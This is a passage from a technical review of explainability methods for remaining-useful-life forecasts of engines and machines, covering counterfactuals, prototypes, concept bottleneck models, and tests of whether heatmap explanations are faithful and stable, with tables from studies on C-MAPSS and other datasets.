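Here $\eta$ is the change to the window, $\hat{R}$ is the forecast RUL and $R^*$ is the target. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero, so the first term vanishes once the forecast reaches the target. $D\eta$ is the difference in $\eta$ from one cycle to the next, and the term containing it penalises spikes. $m$ measures how unusual a window is compared with the training data, accounting for correlations between sensors.

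The user also marks which sensors the search may edit, because some, such as weather sensors, measure conditions nobody can control. The program then restores the edited sensors to their original readings one at a time, starting with the least changed, and keeps each restoration if the forecast still meets the target. This should leave only the changes needed for that forecast.

The network is an LSTM that estimates the chance of failure in each future interval and derives an RUL from those chances. Karazian and colleagues tested the search on C-MAPSS, on its successor N-CMAPSS, which simulates engines on recorded commercial flights, and on real trucks made by Scania. The table gives the share of machines for which the search reached its target:

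| Requested rise in forecast RUL | C-MAPSS (FD001) | N-CMAPSS | Scania trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 92% | 38% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 27% |
| 20% | 53% | 77% | 18% |
| 30% | 60% | 8% | 17% |
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 15% |

For most of the trucks, the search failed to reach even the smallest target. Karazian and colleagues say the search failed at high targets on N-CMAPSS because such large improvements would need unrealistic readings, which their constraints rule out. On C-MAPSS, a separate check classed only 20 to 53 per cent of the edited windows as plausible, depending on the target, so their description of the edits as realistic is somewhat overstated. The check uses only each sensor's average over the window, so a jagged series with a normal average could pass.

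The truck edits passed that check 95.5 per cent of the time, but on average they changed between 84 and 94 per cent of the editable activity counters, which is so many that the edits explain little. The truck that Karazian and colleagues show in detail had far fewer changes than average. Changing three of its eight counters raised the forecast from 77 to 97 cycles.

These searches took one to two seconds per machine, so speed is not the main reason to replace them. *ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and Meisen, 2026) argues that separate searches also give unstable and inconsistent results. It trains a second network to produce a counterfactual for any window in one pass, with separate outputs for where to intervene and how strongly. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* also trains a generator, though for classification. A generator can make mistakes, but software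 can easily catch them by running the proposed readings through the original network and checking whether the forecast changes as intended.

### The TU Delft study: counterfactuals from a Bayesian LSTM

*Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework* (Andringa, Baptista and Santos, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, combines counterfactuals with an estimate of the network's uncertainty. Each weight in its Bayesian LSTM is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. The software runs the network many times on the same window, drawing a new set of weights each time. The average of the outputs is the forecast, and their spread is the uncertainty.

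They used FD001, with windows of 30 cycles and 14 smoothed sensor readings, and capped the RUL at 120 cycles. To find counterfactuals, they used DiCE, an existing program whose objective rewards variety, so it returns several different counterfactuals. Because DiCE cannot handle a table of readings over time, they flattened each window into a row of 420 numbers, let DiCE change them, and folded the result back into a table. They carried each change forward into later cycles to avoid isolated spikes.

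Andringa and colleagues looked for sensor readings that would raise or lower the forecast by 10 cycles. Because the windows overlap, one cycle can appear in 30 of them and receive 30 different suggested readings. They plotted all the suggestions around the actual sensor curve, with those that raise the forecast in green and those that lower it in red. Where the green points cluster, the separate searches gave similar readings. The counterfactuals became less uncertain as engines approached failure.

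They also searched for readings that would make the forecast less uncertain, and added those windows to the training data:

| Counterfactuals added to the training data | Typical error (RMSE, cycles) | Forecasts within 20% of the true RUL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.56 | 74% |
| Lower uncertainty | 8.47 | 79% |
| Lower RUL | 9.01 | 78% |
| Higher RUL | 9.60 | 70% |
| Higher and lower RUL | 10.26 | 68% |

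Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives extra weight to large errors. Andringa and colleagues conclude that a method can improve accuracy and interpretability together. The table supports the accuracy claim for one easy dataset, provided that developers choose the right counterfactuals. The evidence for interpretability consists of plots and the team's interpretation of them.

In the abstract's example, a maintenance action raises a temperature by 1°F, and counterfactuals then reveal that this extended the equipment's life by 30 cycles. That claim goes too far, because the search can show only that the *forecast* would rise by 30 cycles. Andringa and colleagues make much the same point later, when they discuss an engine that runs hot because of poor lubrication. The temperature is a symptom of the poor lubrication, so a counterfactual with a lower temperature is not a repair instruction.

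### Similar histories and prototypes

Engineers often reason from earlier cases, and software can do something similar. Pashami and colleagues list similarity-based matching among the established ways to forecast RUL. The software finds past machines whose readings resembled the current ones and checks how much longer those machines lasted. If five similar engines failed after 31 to 44 more cycles, the engineer has a forecast and the cases it is based on.

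Dimidov and Frank (2026) built a version for FD001 in *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*. An LSTM compresses an engine's last 30 cycles into 64 numbers, called an embedding. The program retrieves the training windows with the closest embeddings and plots those engines' histories beside the current engine's. One of Google's Gemini language models then reads the plot and returns an RUL with a short written explanation.

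All three Gemini models had lower error with retrieved histories than with randomly chosen ones. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an RMSE of 22.7 cycles, compared with 42.0 for always guessing the average RUL and 14.5 for an LSTM from earlier work. The smallest model had an RMSE of 43.1, slightly worse than guessing the average. The stronger the model, the lower the error, so newer models may do better. Dimidov and Frank read some of the written explanations and found them broadly consistent with the plots, but did not evaluate them systematically. An engineer could also ignore the text and study the retrieved histories directly.

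Two histories count as similar when their embeddings are close, which depends on what the LSTM learned to encode. Dimidov and Frank trained theirs to reconstruct the sensor readings in the last cycle of the window. That task doesn't require the embedding to encode how the engine reached those readings, so a slow temperature rise and a sudden jump could end up with nearly the same embedding. If the embedding came from a network trained to forecast RUL instead, an engine with a worn fan and one with a worn compressor might be neighbours simply because both have about 40 cycles left.

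The search also returns the nearest histories even when none of them is close. Dimidov and Frank warn that it could return misleading cases for an engine with a new kind of fault, and their system has no way to flag this.

Prototype networks build the comparison with similar cases into the model. During training they learn a small set of typical examples, called prototypes, and they classify a new input by its distance from each one. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) introduced ProSeNet, a prototype network for sequences. The explanation is part of the calculation in these networks, but it still relies on the measure of similarity the network has learned.

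Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested how far a network's measure of similarity differs from a person's, using networks that identify bird species by comparing parts of photographs. They added noise too faint for people to see. The networks still classified the birds correctly, but matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. In another experiment, they compressed the training images of half the species. When they showed the network uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although people could hardly see a difference. The network had learned to rely on traces of the compression, and its explanations did not reveal this.

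The problem shown in the compression experiment could also arise in maintenance. If most of the failed machines in the training data came from one plant with an older data logger, the network could treat the logger's rounding as part of the resemblance. Few people could spot this in 14 sensor curves as easily as they would notice a head matched to a stomach. *This looks like what?* (2025) suggests changing one property of the input, such as its colour, to see whether the prototype still matches. An engineer's software could flatten the temperature rise in the current window and check whether the window still matches the same engines.

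### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model trained to copy the forecasts of a complicated one. A decision tree fitted to an LSTM's forecasts across a whole fleet is a global surrogate, and LIME's linear model is a local one.

In *Integrating Network Theory and SHAP Analysis for Enhanced RUL Prediction in Aeronautics*, Alomari, Baptista and Andó (2024) combined recurrent and convolutional layers in an RUL network for N-CMAPSS. They computed SHAP interaction values, which measure how much two sensors contribute jointly, on a surrogate of that network and drew the results as a diagram with sensors as nodes and interactions as links. The links describe the original network only as far as the surrogate copies it. Even if the surrogate matches the network closely on average, it could still be wrong about the engine that triggered today's alert.

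### Concept bottlenecks: name the worn component, then forecast

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a few properties that people have names for, then calculates its final output from them. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Forest, Rombach and Fink, 2024) was the first paper to apply the design to RUL. Its four concepts are whether an engine's fan, high-pressure compressor, high-pressure turbine and low-pressure turbine are each degraded or healthy.

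They used a convolutional network, which applies small filters along the window, and suggest recurrent versions as future work. Training minimises the error in the RUL plus a penalty for naming the wrong components:

$\text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda \cdot \text{BCE}(c, \hat{c})$

MSE is the mean squared error of the forecast, BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the penalty, $c$ holds the true conditions of the parts, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. A single linear layer then turns the concepts into an RUL.

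Forest and colleagues compared four bottlenecks with two ordinary networks on engines that each had one worn part. They also tested corrections in which an expert inspects a component the model has flagged and, if it is worn, sets that concept to 1 for all later cycles.

| Model | What the final layer receives | RMSE (cycles) | RMSE after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 256 unnamed features | 6.79 | – |
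| Ordinary network that also classifies faults | 256 unnamed features | 6.27 | – |
| Boolean bottleneck | 4 yes-or-no values | 12.50 | 13.59 |
| Fuzzy bottleneck | 4 values between 0 and 1 | 8.08 | 10.87 |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 4 such values and 60 unnamed ones | 6.65 | 6.39 |
| Concept embedding model | 16 numbers for each of 4 parts | 6.15 | 5.96 |

The Boolean model does badly for a simple reason. Four yes-or-no values have only 16 combinations, so it can produce at most 16 different forecasts for a window. The concept embedding model gets around this by learning two lists of 16 numbers for each part, one for "degraded" and one for "healthy", and mixing them according to the probability $p$ that the part is degraded:

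$\hat{c} = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$

This model identified the parts' condition correctly 96 per cent of the time. On a second set of engines, some of which had wear in both turbines, accuracy fell to 84 per cent. The model tended to flag only the more worn turbine, so a crew that trusted it could leave the other unrepaired.

Corrections reduced the error of the two better bottlenecks by about 4 per cent. They can only lower the forecast, since they always raise a concept to 1, and they mostly fixed cases where the model had overestimated the RUL. The corrections came from the simulator's records, not from inspections by a real expert. A real inspection costs money, and a crew that has just confirmed a worn turbine may care more about the turbine than about a slightly better RUL forecast.

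### The argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. Her premise is that a surrogate, a separate model used to explain the network, must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the network on every window, the operator could discard the network and use the surrogate. This is persuasive for surrogates, but some post-hoc explanations are not copies of the network. A counterfactual states what the network would forecast for one altered window, which anyone with access to the network can confirm, so it can be accurate even though it is incomplete.

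Rudin next argues that even a correct explanation may leave out too much. A heatmap shows which readings mattered but not what the network did with them. Forest and colleagues agree, and add that attributions for sensor data are often so noisy and scattered that even experts struggle to use them.

The argument also depends on readable models being accurate enough, and Rudin denied that models generally have to be opaque to be accurate. The concept embedding model is as accurate as the ordinary networks, with an error of 6.15 cycles, but it isn't fully readable. It passes 64 numbers to its final layer, and only the four probabilities have a meaning an engineer could check. Forest and colleagues call this model interpretable and the hybrid only partially so, although both pass 64 numbers forward. The models that use only named concepts, which come closest to what Rudin asked for, had errors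 of 8.08 and 12.50 cycles.

One compromise is to make only part of the model readable. *Forecasting remaining useful life* (Kraus and Feuerriegel, 2019) adds together a standard lifetime curve, a linear term and a recurrent network that accounts for whatever the other two miss. An engineer can read the first two parts, which is most useful when the recurrent network contributes little to the forecast.

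Readable concepts also need labels. N-CMAPSS supplies the condition of every part because it is a simulation, whereas an operator must rely on inspections and repair records. Forest and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no label for each part is enough, and that crews can record it when they service a failed machine. Their two better models still forecast RUL well when only one of the four parts was labelled, though a model trained that way cannot indicate the condition of the other three.

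Rudin's case assumes that the concepts a person reads mean what their names say, and the most damaging reply is that they can carry hidden information. Forest and colleagues trained a fuzzy bottleneck with the fan as its only concept and ran it on an engine with a healthy fan and a worn low-pressure turbine. The fan value should have stayed at zero, but it climbed steadily toward 0.5 as the engine neared failure. It was passing information about the time left before failure to the final layer, while staying low enough to avoid much of the penalty for naming the wrong part. An engineer watching that value would have thought the fan was slowly wearing out. This probably also explains why corrections hurt the fuzzy model, since fixing a value at 1 erases any information about the remaining time stored in it.

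*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptTime, a system meant to avoid both the labelling and the leakage. ConceptTime first learns to predict the next reading from the earlier ones. It divides a recording where the readings depart most from those predictions, then groups the segments into 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Only the final classifier trains on labels. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that the concepts therefore cannot carry hidden label information, although the researchers do use labelled validation data to choose the number of segments and how to summarise them. ConceptTime also measures how far each segment lies from the nearest concept, so it can decline to classify a recording unlike anything it has learned.

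Across 17 benchmarks, including some on fault diagnosis, ConceptTime was competitive with opaque classifiers and beat the other interpretable methods. It has not yet been used to forecast RUL. Its concepts are groups of segments where the predictor erred in similar ways, so someone still has to work out whether group 7 indicates a worn turbine. The classifier that combines the concepts is a small neural network with thousands of weights.

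## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

A heatmap, a counterfactual or a prototype can look sensible and still misdescribe the network. The explanations from a model built to be readable can also be wrong, as Forest and colleagues showed with the fan value that climbed on an engine with a healthy fan. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise researchers to treat built-in readability as a claim and test it as they would a post-hoc explanation.

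Most of the tests change the sensor readings or repeat the calculation, then compare the results. Replacing the readings that a heatmap highlights should change the forecast. The heatmap should stay much the same when a little sensor noise is added or the calculation is repeated.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model is right or the explanation is faithful. Under Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a faithful explanation also need not be right about the machine. If a network forecasts failures from the outdoor temperature, a faithful heatmap highlights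 that temperature, even if it is a poor basis for the forecast.

Suppose a network forecasts that an engine with a worn compressor will fail in 40 cycles, and the heatmap highlights the temperature at the compressor outlet, as an engineer would expect. But when software replaces that sensor's 30 readings with healthy ones, the forecast rises only to 41. Replacing them adds at most one cycle, whichever other sensors' readings the software also replaces. Healthy fuel-flow readings raise the forecast to 78. The heatmap is plausible but unfaithful, because the network hardly used the compressor temperature. An engineer who trusts the heatmap will think the forecast confirms a suspicion about that temperature.

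Asking experts to rate heatmaps cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge this would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject users' performance as a test of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

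Their guidelines also rule out using known correct answers to test faithfulness, which is a problem for work on C-MAPSS. Every engine in FD001 has a worn compressor, so a method could highlight compressor sensors on all of them and still misdescribe a network that relied on other inputs.

No agreed formula for faithfulness exists. Jacovi and Goldberg find that researchers' tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing:

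- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so they should get the same explanation. The two networks with identical outputs and different LRP scores, which Sundararajan and colleagues built, count against LRP on this assumption.
- A model reasons similarly about similar inputs that lead to similar outputs. Tests of stability depend on this.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deletion tests depend on this, and duplicate thermocouples violate it.

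Every explanation leaves something out, so a critic can always find a window of sensor data where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and kind of input. A heatmap could be faithful enough to use on engines close to failure but not on healthy ones.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, software ranks the cells of a window by their scores, replaces the highest-ranked cells with reference values and records how far the forecast moves. Over $N$ windows, the average movement after replacing $k$ cells is

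$D(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|f(x_n) - f(x_n^{-k})\big|$

where $x_n^{-k}$ is window $n$ without its top $k$ cells. An insertion test starts from a window of reference values and restores the highest-ranked cells. It measures the distance that remains between the new forecast and the original one. A faithful ranking should produce a large movement under deletion and leave a small distance under insertion, both after only a few cells.

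Deletion tests whether the highlighted readings are necessary for the forecast, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. With the duplicate thermocouples, deleting A alone does not change the forecast because B still reads hot, but inserting A alone into a healthy window immediately lowers the forecast from 125 cycles to 85.

Studies of image models have found the same conflict. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that methods that did well on deletion did badly on insertion, and vice versa. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that the order of methods changed under insertion. Insertion tended to favour broader maps, and the paper does not use it to rank methods.

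It also matters which parts of the signal the software deletes. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) tested a network that estimates heart rate from an optical pulse signal. Deleting the top 3 per cent of the signal's frequency components changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute, while deleting the top 3 per cent of its time points changed it by 10. Vibration sensors on a bearing produce similar rhythmic signals, so a heatmap over time may be the wrong format for them.

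### Comparing with a random order

Replacing 84 of a window's 420 readings will change most forecasts, whichever readings are chosen. A deletion result therefore needs a control, and the simplest is to delete the same number of readings at random. *Time series saliency maps* reports a second experiment, on brain recordings, in which deleting the highest-scored component changed the network's output by 0.177, about 21 times the change of 0.0083 from deleting a random component.

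Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran this control on a forecasting problem in September. The network, a convolutional one, predicts grocery sales for 174,685 combinations of shop and product. For 30 of these series, chosen at random, Kechyn masked the inputs in order of their scores and then in random order, and measured the gap between the two curves:

| Test | Average gap over random order | Spread between series (standard deviation) | p-value |
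|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The scores clearly beat a random order on average, and did so again with five different random seeds. The variation between series matters more to somebody looking at a single alert. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the scores did no better than random on nearly one series in five under deletion and more than one in four under insertion. Kechyn also warns against assuming that the method explains every series equally well. The tested scores appear to come from a SHAP estimator rather than the paper's proposed grouped method, so the result supports the SHAP estimator more directly.

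Another control is to delete the lowest-scored cells first. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use it to compute a degradation score for classifiers:

$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(P^{\text{least}}_i - P^{\text{most}}_i\big)$

Here $P_i$ is the network's confidence in its original answer after $i$ deletions, starting with either the least or the most relevant cells. A score near 1 is ideal, 0 means the order makes no difference, and a negative score means the ranking is backwards. Integrated Gradients and occlusion did well on the four datasets. Plain gradients often scored around zero or below, so their heatmaps often ranked cells no better than chance.

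### Altered windows that resemble no real machine

The main objection to deletion is that it feeds the network data unlike its training data. If software replaces scattered temperature readings with the average, the altered trace jumps between hot and normal from one flight to the next, which doesn't happen in a real engine. The forecast may then change because the trace is unrealistic, not because the deleted readings mattered. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found that a standard deletion measure sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

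Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier may also learn to associate a replacement value, such as zero, with one particular class. Replacing important readings with zeros would then strengthen a prediction of that class instead of weakening it. They cite earlier work that tried 16 ways of replacing readings. On most datasets, no more than 60 per cent of the samples ever changed class.

In C-MAPSS, a sensor's training average is fairly close to a healthy reading because wear accelerates late in life. When zero represents that average, zeroing cells may barely change the forecast for a healthy engine but change it a lot for a worn one, even if both heatmaps are equally good. Developers should therefore report deletion results separately for long and short forecasts. For classifiers, Baer and colleagues subtract half the difference between two classes' scores from their average. A method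 that scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 instead of 0.5.

In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), the same team compared deletion scores with how well heatmaps located a known pattern. They hid a pulse, a wave, a trend or a change of level in random noise, and trained networks to tell a strong or long version from a weak or short one. Heatmaps located the pattern better for the strong or long class in seven of eight datasets, but deletion scores were better for the weak or short class in six of the eight. For individual series, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

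This is a serious warning, but it doesn't show that the deletion measure is at fault. The known answer marks where the team put the pattern, and a network may use only part of that pattern. To recognise a change of level, for example, it needs only the edges, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. A heatmap that marks only the edges would be faithful but still score badly against the known answer. The experiments also used only single-sensor data and included no recurrent networks.

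### Retraining and other remedies

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR deletes the highest-scored inputs from all the training and test data, then trains a new network on what remains. Because this network was trained on data altered in the same way as the test data, a drop in accuracy should mean that the deleted inputs carried useful information.

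However, the new network is not the one that sent the alert. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds a dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular model. Redundant sensors are also a problem here, because accuracy may not drop until ROAR has removed all of them. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since each method needs its own networks and the original paper trained five for every level of deletion.

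*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring image heatmaps before running ROAR improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a heatmap describe the network better. The cause seems to be the shape of the deleted region. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left the retrained network 71 per cent accurate, while removing a random rectangle of the same size left it 28 per cent accurate. On sensor data, a heatmap that highlights one unbroken stretch of cycles might likewise score better without describing the network better.

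ROAD, a later variant, fills the gaps with estimated values and does not retrain. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), ROAD's designers showed that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the right answer to a network. But blurring improved ROAD results in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons, so ROAD has not removed the bias.

*F-Fidelity* trains the network a little further on windows with randomly hidden cells, so that it learns to handle gaps. The test then deletes a random subset of the highlighted cells, never more than were hidden during that training. If the training hid up to 10 per cent of a 420-cell window and a heatmap highlights 84 cells, the test removes at most 42 of them. Zheng and colleagues checked the method on explanations they had deliberately degraded by increasing amounts, so they knew the correct ranking from best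 to worst. *F-Fidelity* recovered that ranking better than earlier measures on images, text and time series. The test evaluates the further-trained network rather than the original, but the operator can easily resolve this by using the further-trained network for the real forecasts too.

Other remedies leave the network unchanged. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) weights each step of the deletion curve by how normal the altered input looks. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* generates a new input without the highlighted content and compares the result with random deletions of the same size. For an engine, the second method would replace a hot temperature trace with one that a healthy engine would produce at the same load.

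An easier precaution is to repeat the test with several replacement values. Abeywickrama and colleagues specify three for ConceptTime, along with random and reversed orders as controls. The choice of values can change the result. For example, *TempShap* lost its advantage over occlusion when Zhao and colleagues filled the gaps with more realistic readings.

### Randomization checks

A randomization check tests whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. Software replaces the trained weights with random numbers, recomputes the heatmap for the same window and compares the two. Random weights contain no information about engines, so if the heatmap hardly changes, it was not showing what the trained network had learned. In another version, developers train a network on shuffled failure dates and compare its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the correct dates.

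The check matters for Integrated Gradients because each score depends on both the gradients and the reading's distance from the reference, and random weights change only the gradients. When the reference is the average, an unusual reading can therefore stand out on the heatmap even if the network's weights are random. An engineer would probably find that heatmap plausible, because engineers look for unusual readings. Occlusion has a milder form of the same problem, because replacing a reading that already equals its reference doesn't change the output of any network.

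### Stability under noise, reruns and retraining

An explanation can be unstable in three ways. It may change with slight sensor noise even though the forecast stays the same. It may change when the method is run again on the same window, as happens with LIME because it uses randomly altered copies of the window. It may also change when the operator retrains the network, for instance after adding last year's failures to the data.

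To measure the effect of noise, researchers often divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and take the largest ratio among nearby windows:

$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of scores for window $x$, and a smaller $L$ means a more stable explanation. The ratio makes sense only where the forecast hardly changes. If a small rise in pressure moves the forecast from 90 cycles to 40, a faithful explanation should change too.

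A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, and the two properties can conflict. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, the method that altered image regions and measured the effect did best on the deletion test of faithfulness but was the least stable, while a gradient method was the most stable.

Benguessoum, Lourenço and colleagues, in *Through the Lens of Explainability*, found a similar tension on real records from seven industrial furnaces. They forecast how many runs a furnace had left and explained the forecasts with LRP:

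| Network | Typical error (RMSE, runs) | Average sensitivity of the explanation to small input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 36.59 | 0.35 |
| LSTM | 16.89 | 0.78 |
| LSTM with attention | 9.59 | 0.80 |

Benguessoum and colleagues conclude that operators must trade accuracy against explainability. They attribute the convolutional network's stable explanations to its design, but the network may have responded less to its inputs, which would also help explain its large errors. Few operators should accept more than twice the error for a more stable heatmap.

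### The October 2026 test on C-MAPSS

The most direct test of RUL heatmaps so far is *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, which Nguyen and colleagues published in October 2026. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer, all deliberately small and ordinary, on FD001 and FD003, with 30-cycle windows and the usual cap of 125. A transformer compares all the cycles in a window with one another, using weights called attention. On FD001, the LSTM had a typical error of 15.5 cycles and the transformer 16.1.

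Nguyen and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap on 40 test engines. For the LSTM, they computed Integrated Gradients with zero as the reference, and they used occlusion, zeroing three consecutive cycles of one sensor at a time. The third heatmap showed how much attention the transformer's last layer gave to each cycle.

For the deletion test, they ranked the cells by absolute score and zeroed up to 40 per cent of them. For insertion, they restored the top cells to a window of zeros. They tested stability by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the rescaled readings, and by training a second LSTM from a different random seed. They measured both kinds of stability with a rank correlation, which is 1 when all the cells are in the same order in two heatmaps and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

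| FD001 | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LSTM | LSTM | transformer |
| Change in RUL after deleting the top 20% (cycles) | 35.8 | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| Distance left after inserting the top 20% (cycles) | 11.7 | 10.7 | 39.1 |
| Rank correlation under noise | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Rank correlation across two training seeds | 0.634 | 0.559 | – |

Deleting the cells that Integrated Gradients or occlusion scored highest changed the forecast by more than twice the LSTM's typical error. The attention heatmap did much worse on both tests. It was just as stable under noise, however, so testing noise stability alone would not have revealed the difference. Nguyen and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or occlusion and would use attention only to show timing. They also advise engineers to file the deletion results with the heatmap.

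The comparison with attention is weaker than it appears in the table, because attention was tested on a different network, a transformer, which may react less to zeros than the LSTM does. Running Integrated Gradients on the transformer would have settled this. The attention heatmap also gives every sensor in a cycle the same score, so its top 20 per cent consists of six whole cycles, while the other methods can select individual cells from anywhere in the window. If only a few sensors matter, most of the cells deleted using attention are unimportant.

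Occlusion has an advantage in this test because both the method and the test set cells to zero. Integrated Gradients still matched it on FD001, which counts in favour of Integrated Gradients, although that method also used a baseline of zero.

The largest gap in Nguyen and colleagues' report is the lack of a random-order control. The 36-cycle shift in the LSTM's forecast would be strong evidence of faithfulness if zeroing a random fifth of the cells moved the forecast by 5 cycles, but only modest evidence if it moved the forecast by 25. The table also doesn't show whether the 13-cycle shift for attention beats chance. Other researchers could easily add the control, since it needs only another pass over the same 40 engines and no new training.

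They repeated the deletion test on the subsets with six operating conditions, using one LSTM and 20 engines for each. Deleting the top 20 per cent moved the forecast as follows:

| Subset | Typical error (cycles) | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD002 | 17.9 | 41.5 | 60.8 |
| FD004 | 20.4 | 35.1 | 51.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues take this as confirming the ranking, but they did not test attention on these subsets. The replacement value is also more doubtful here, because they appear to have rescaled each sensor over all six conditions together, so a zero may match none of the conditions. Part of the 61 cycles could come from windows that mix two operating conditions. Occlusion selects the cells where a zero has the most effect, so it would find such places more readily than Integrated Gradients.

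The correlation of 0.98 in the stability test is reassuring but unsurprising, because the noise was slight, at 5 per cent of each sensor's usual variation. Nguyen and colleagues say this level is a convention, not a figure from a sensor's data sheet.

The correlations of 0.63 and 0.56 between training seeds matter more because operators do retrain their networks. The second LSTM may have learned to rely on different sensors, in which case a faithful heatmap should change, or the methods may give different scores to networks that work in much the same way. Comparing one pair of networks cannot show which happened. Some of the agreement may also come from the window alone, because both methods give low scores to readings near zero in any network. A randomization check would show how much agreement remains when one of the networks has learned nothing. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Sanity checks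 for saliency maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) for the warning that heatmaps can be independent of the model, but they report no randomization check.

### Identical inputs, different explanations

In *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023) applied eight quality measures to explanations of RUL forecasts. Their convolutional network, trained on N-CMAPSS, had come third in a 2021 forecasting competition. They used LIME, SHAP, LRP, plain gradients and Grad-CAM to explain its forecasts for 256 windows, each with 20 sensor and operating variables over 160 time steps. Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from the gradients at one of the network's convolutional layers.

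LIME and SHAP have to replace parts of the window, and the team tried five replacement values. They then checked whether identical inputs got identical explanations, and whether similar inputs got similar ones:

| Replacement value | Identity, LIME | Identity, SHAP | Stability, LIME | Stability, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the segment | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.130 | 0.033 |
| Random, bell-shaped | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.131 | 0.037 |
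| Random, uniform | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.109 | 0.027 |
| Always zero | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.554 | 0.226 |
| Always one | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.349 | 0.200 |

With random values, the same window almost never got the same explanation twice, so an engineer who reopened an alert could find a different ranking. With a fixed value, the scores were the same every time. The result for segment averages is puzzling because a given segment's average doesn't change between runs, and Solís-Martín and colleagues don't explain it.

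A fixed value makes an explanation repeatable, but zero and one gave different results on the other measures, so repeatability doesn't show which value is right. LIME with zeros also scored best on selectivity, the paper's version of a deletion test. That test also deletes readings by setting them to zero, so LIME probably had the same kind of advantage as occlusion did in the 2026 study.

### When the quality measures disagree

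Solís-Martín and colleagues named Grad-CAM the best method because it had the highest value on five of the eight measures. Two of those were ties at or near the maximum. Counting two others, coherence and congruency, in its favor looks like a mistake, because lower values are better on both. Coherence is the change in forecast error after software removes the unimportant readings, and congruency is how much that change varies from window to window. If the readings are unimportant, removing them should hardly change the error.

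Under the interpretation in *Enhancing Explainability in Predictive Maintenance* (Ndao, Youness and colleagues, 2024), Grad-CAM had the worst coherence and congruency of all 13 configurations. It would also come last on completeness, the ratio of the error after removal to the error before, which should be close to 1. Stability would then be the only metric on which Grad-CAM clearly did best.

The two papers also describe a measure called acumen in opposite ways. Solís-Martín and colleagues, who invented it, say an important reading should become one of the least important after software overwrites it. Ndao and colleagues use the same formula but say the reading should remain important. The original description makes more sense, since a method should stop highlighting a reading that no longer contains information.

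Ndao and colleagues trained LSTMs on FD004 with 120 combinations of window length, smoothing and RUL cap. They explained the forecasts with LIME, SHAP and L2X, a method that trains a second model to select the most informative inputs. For Engine 20, the three methods gave these sensors as the most important:

| Method | Most important sensors for Engine 20 |
|---|---|
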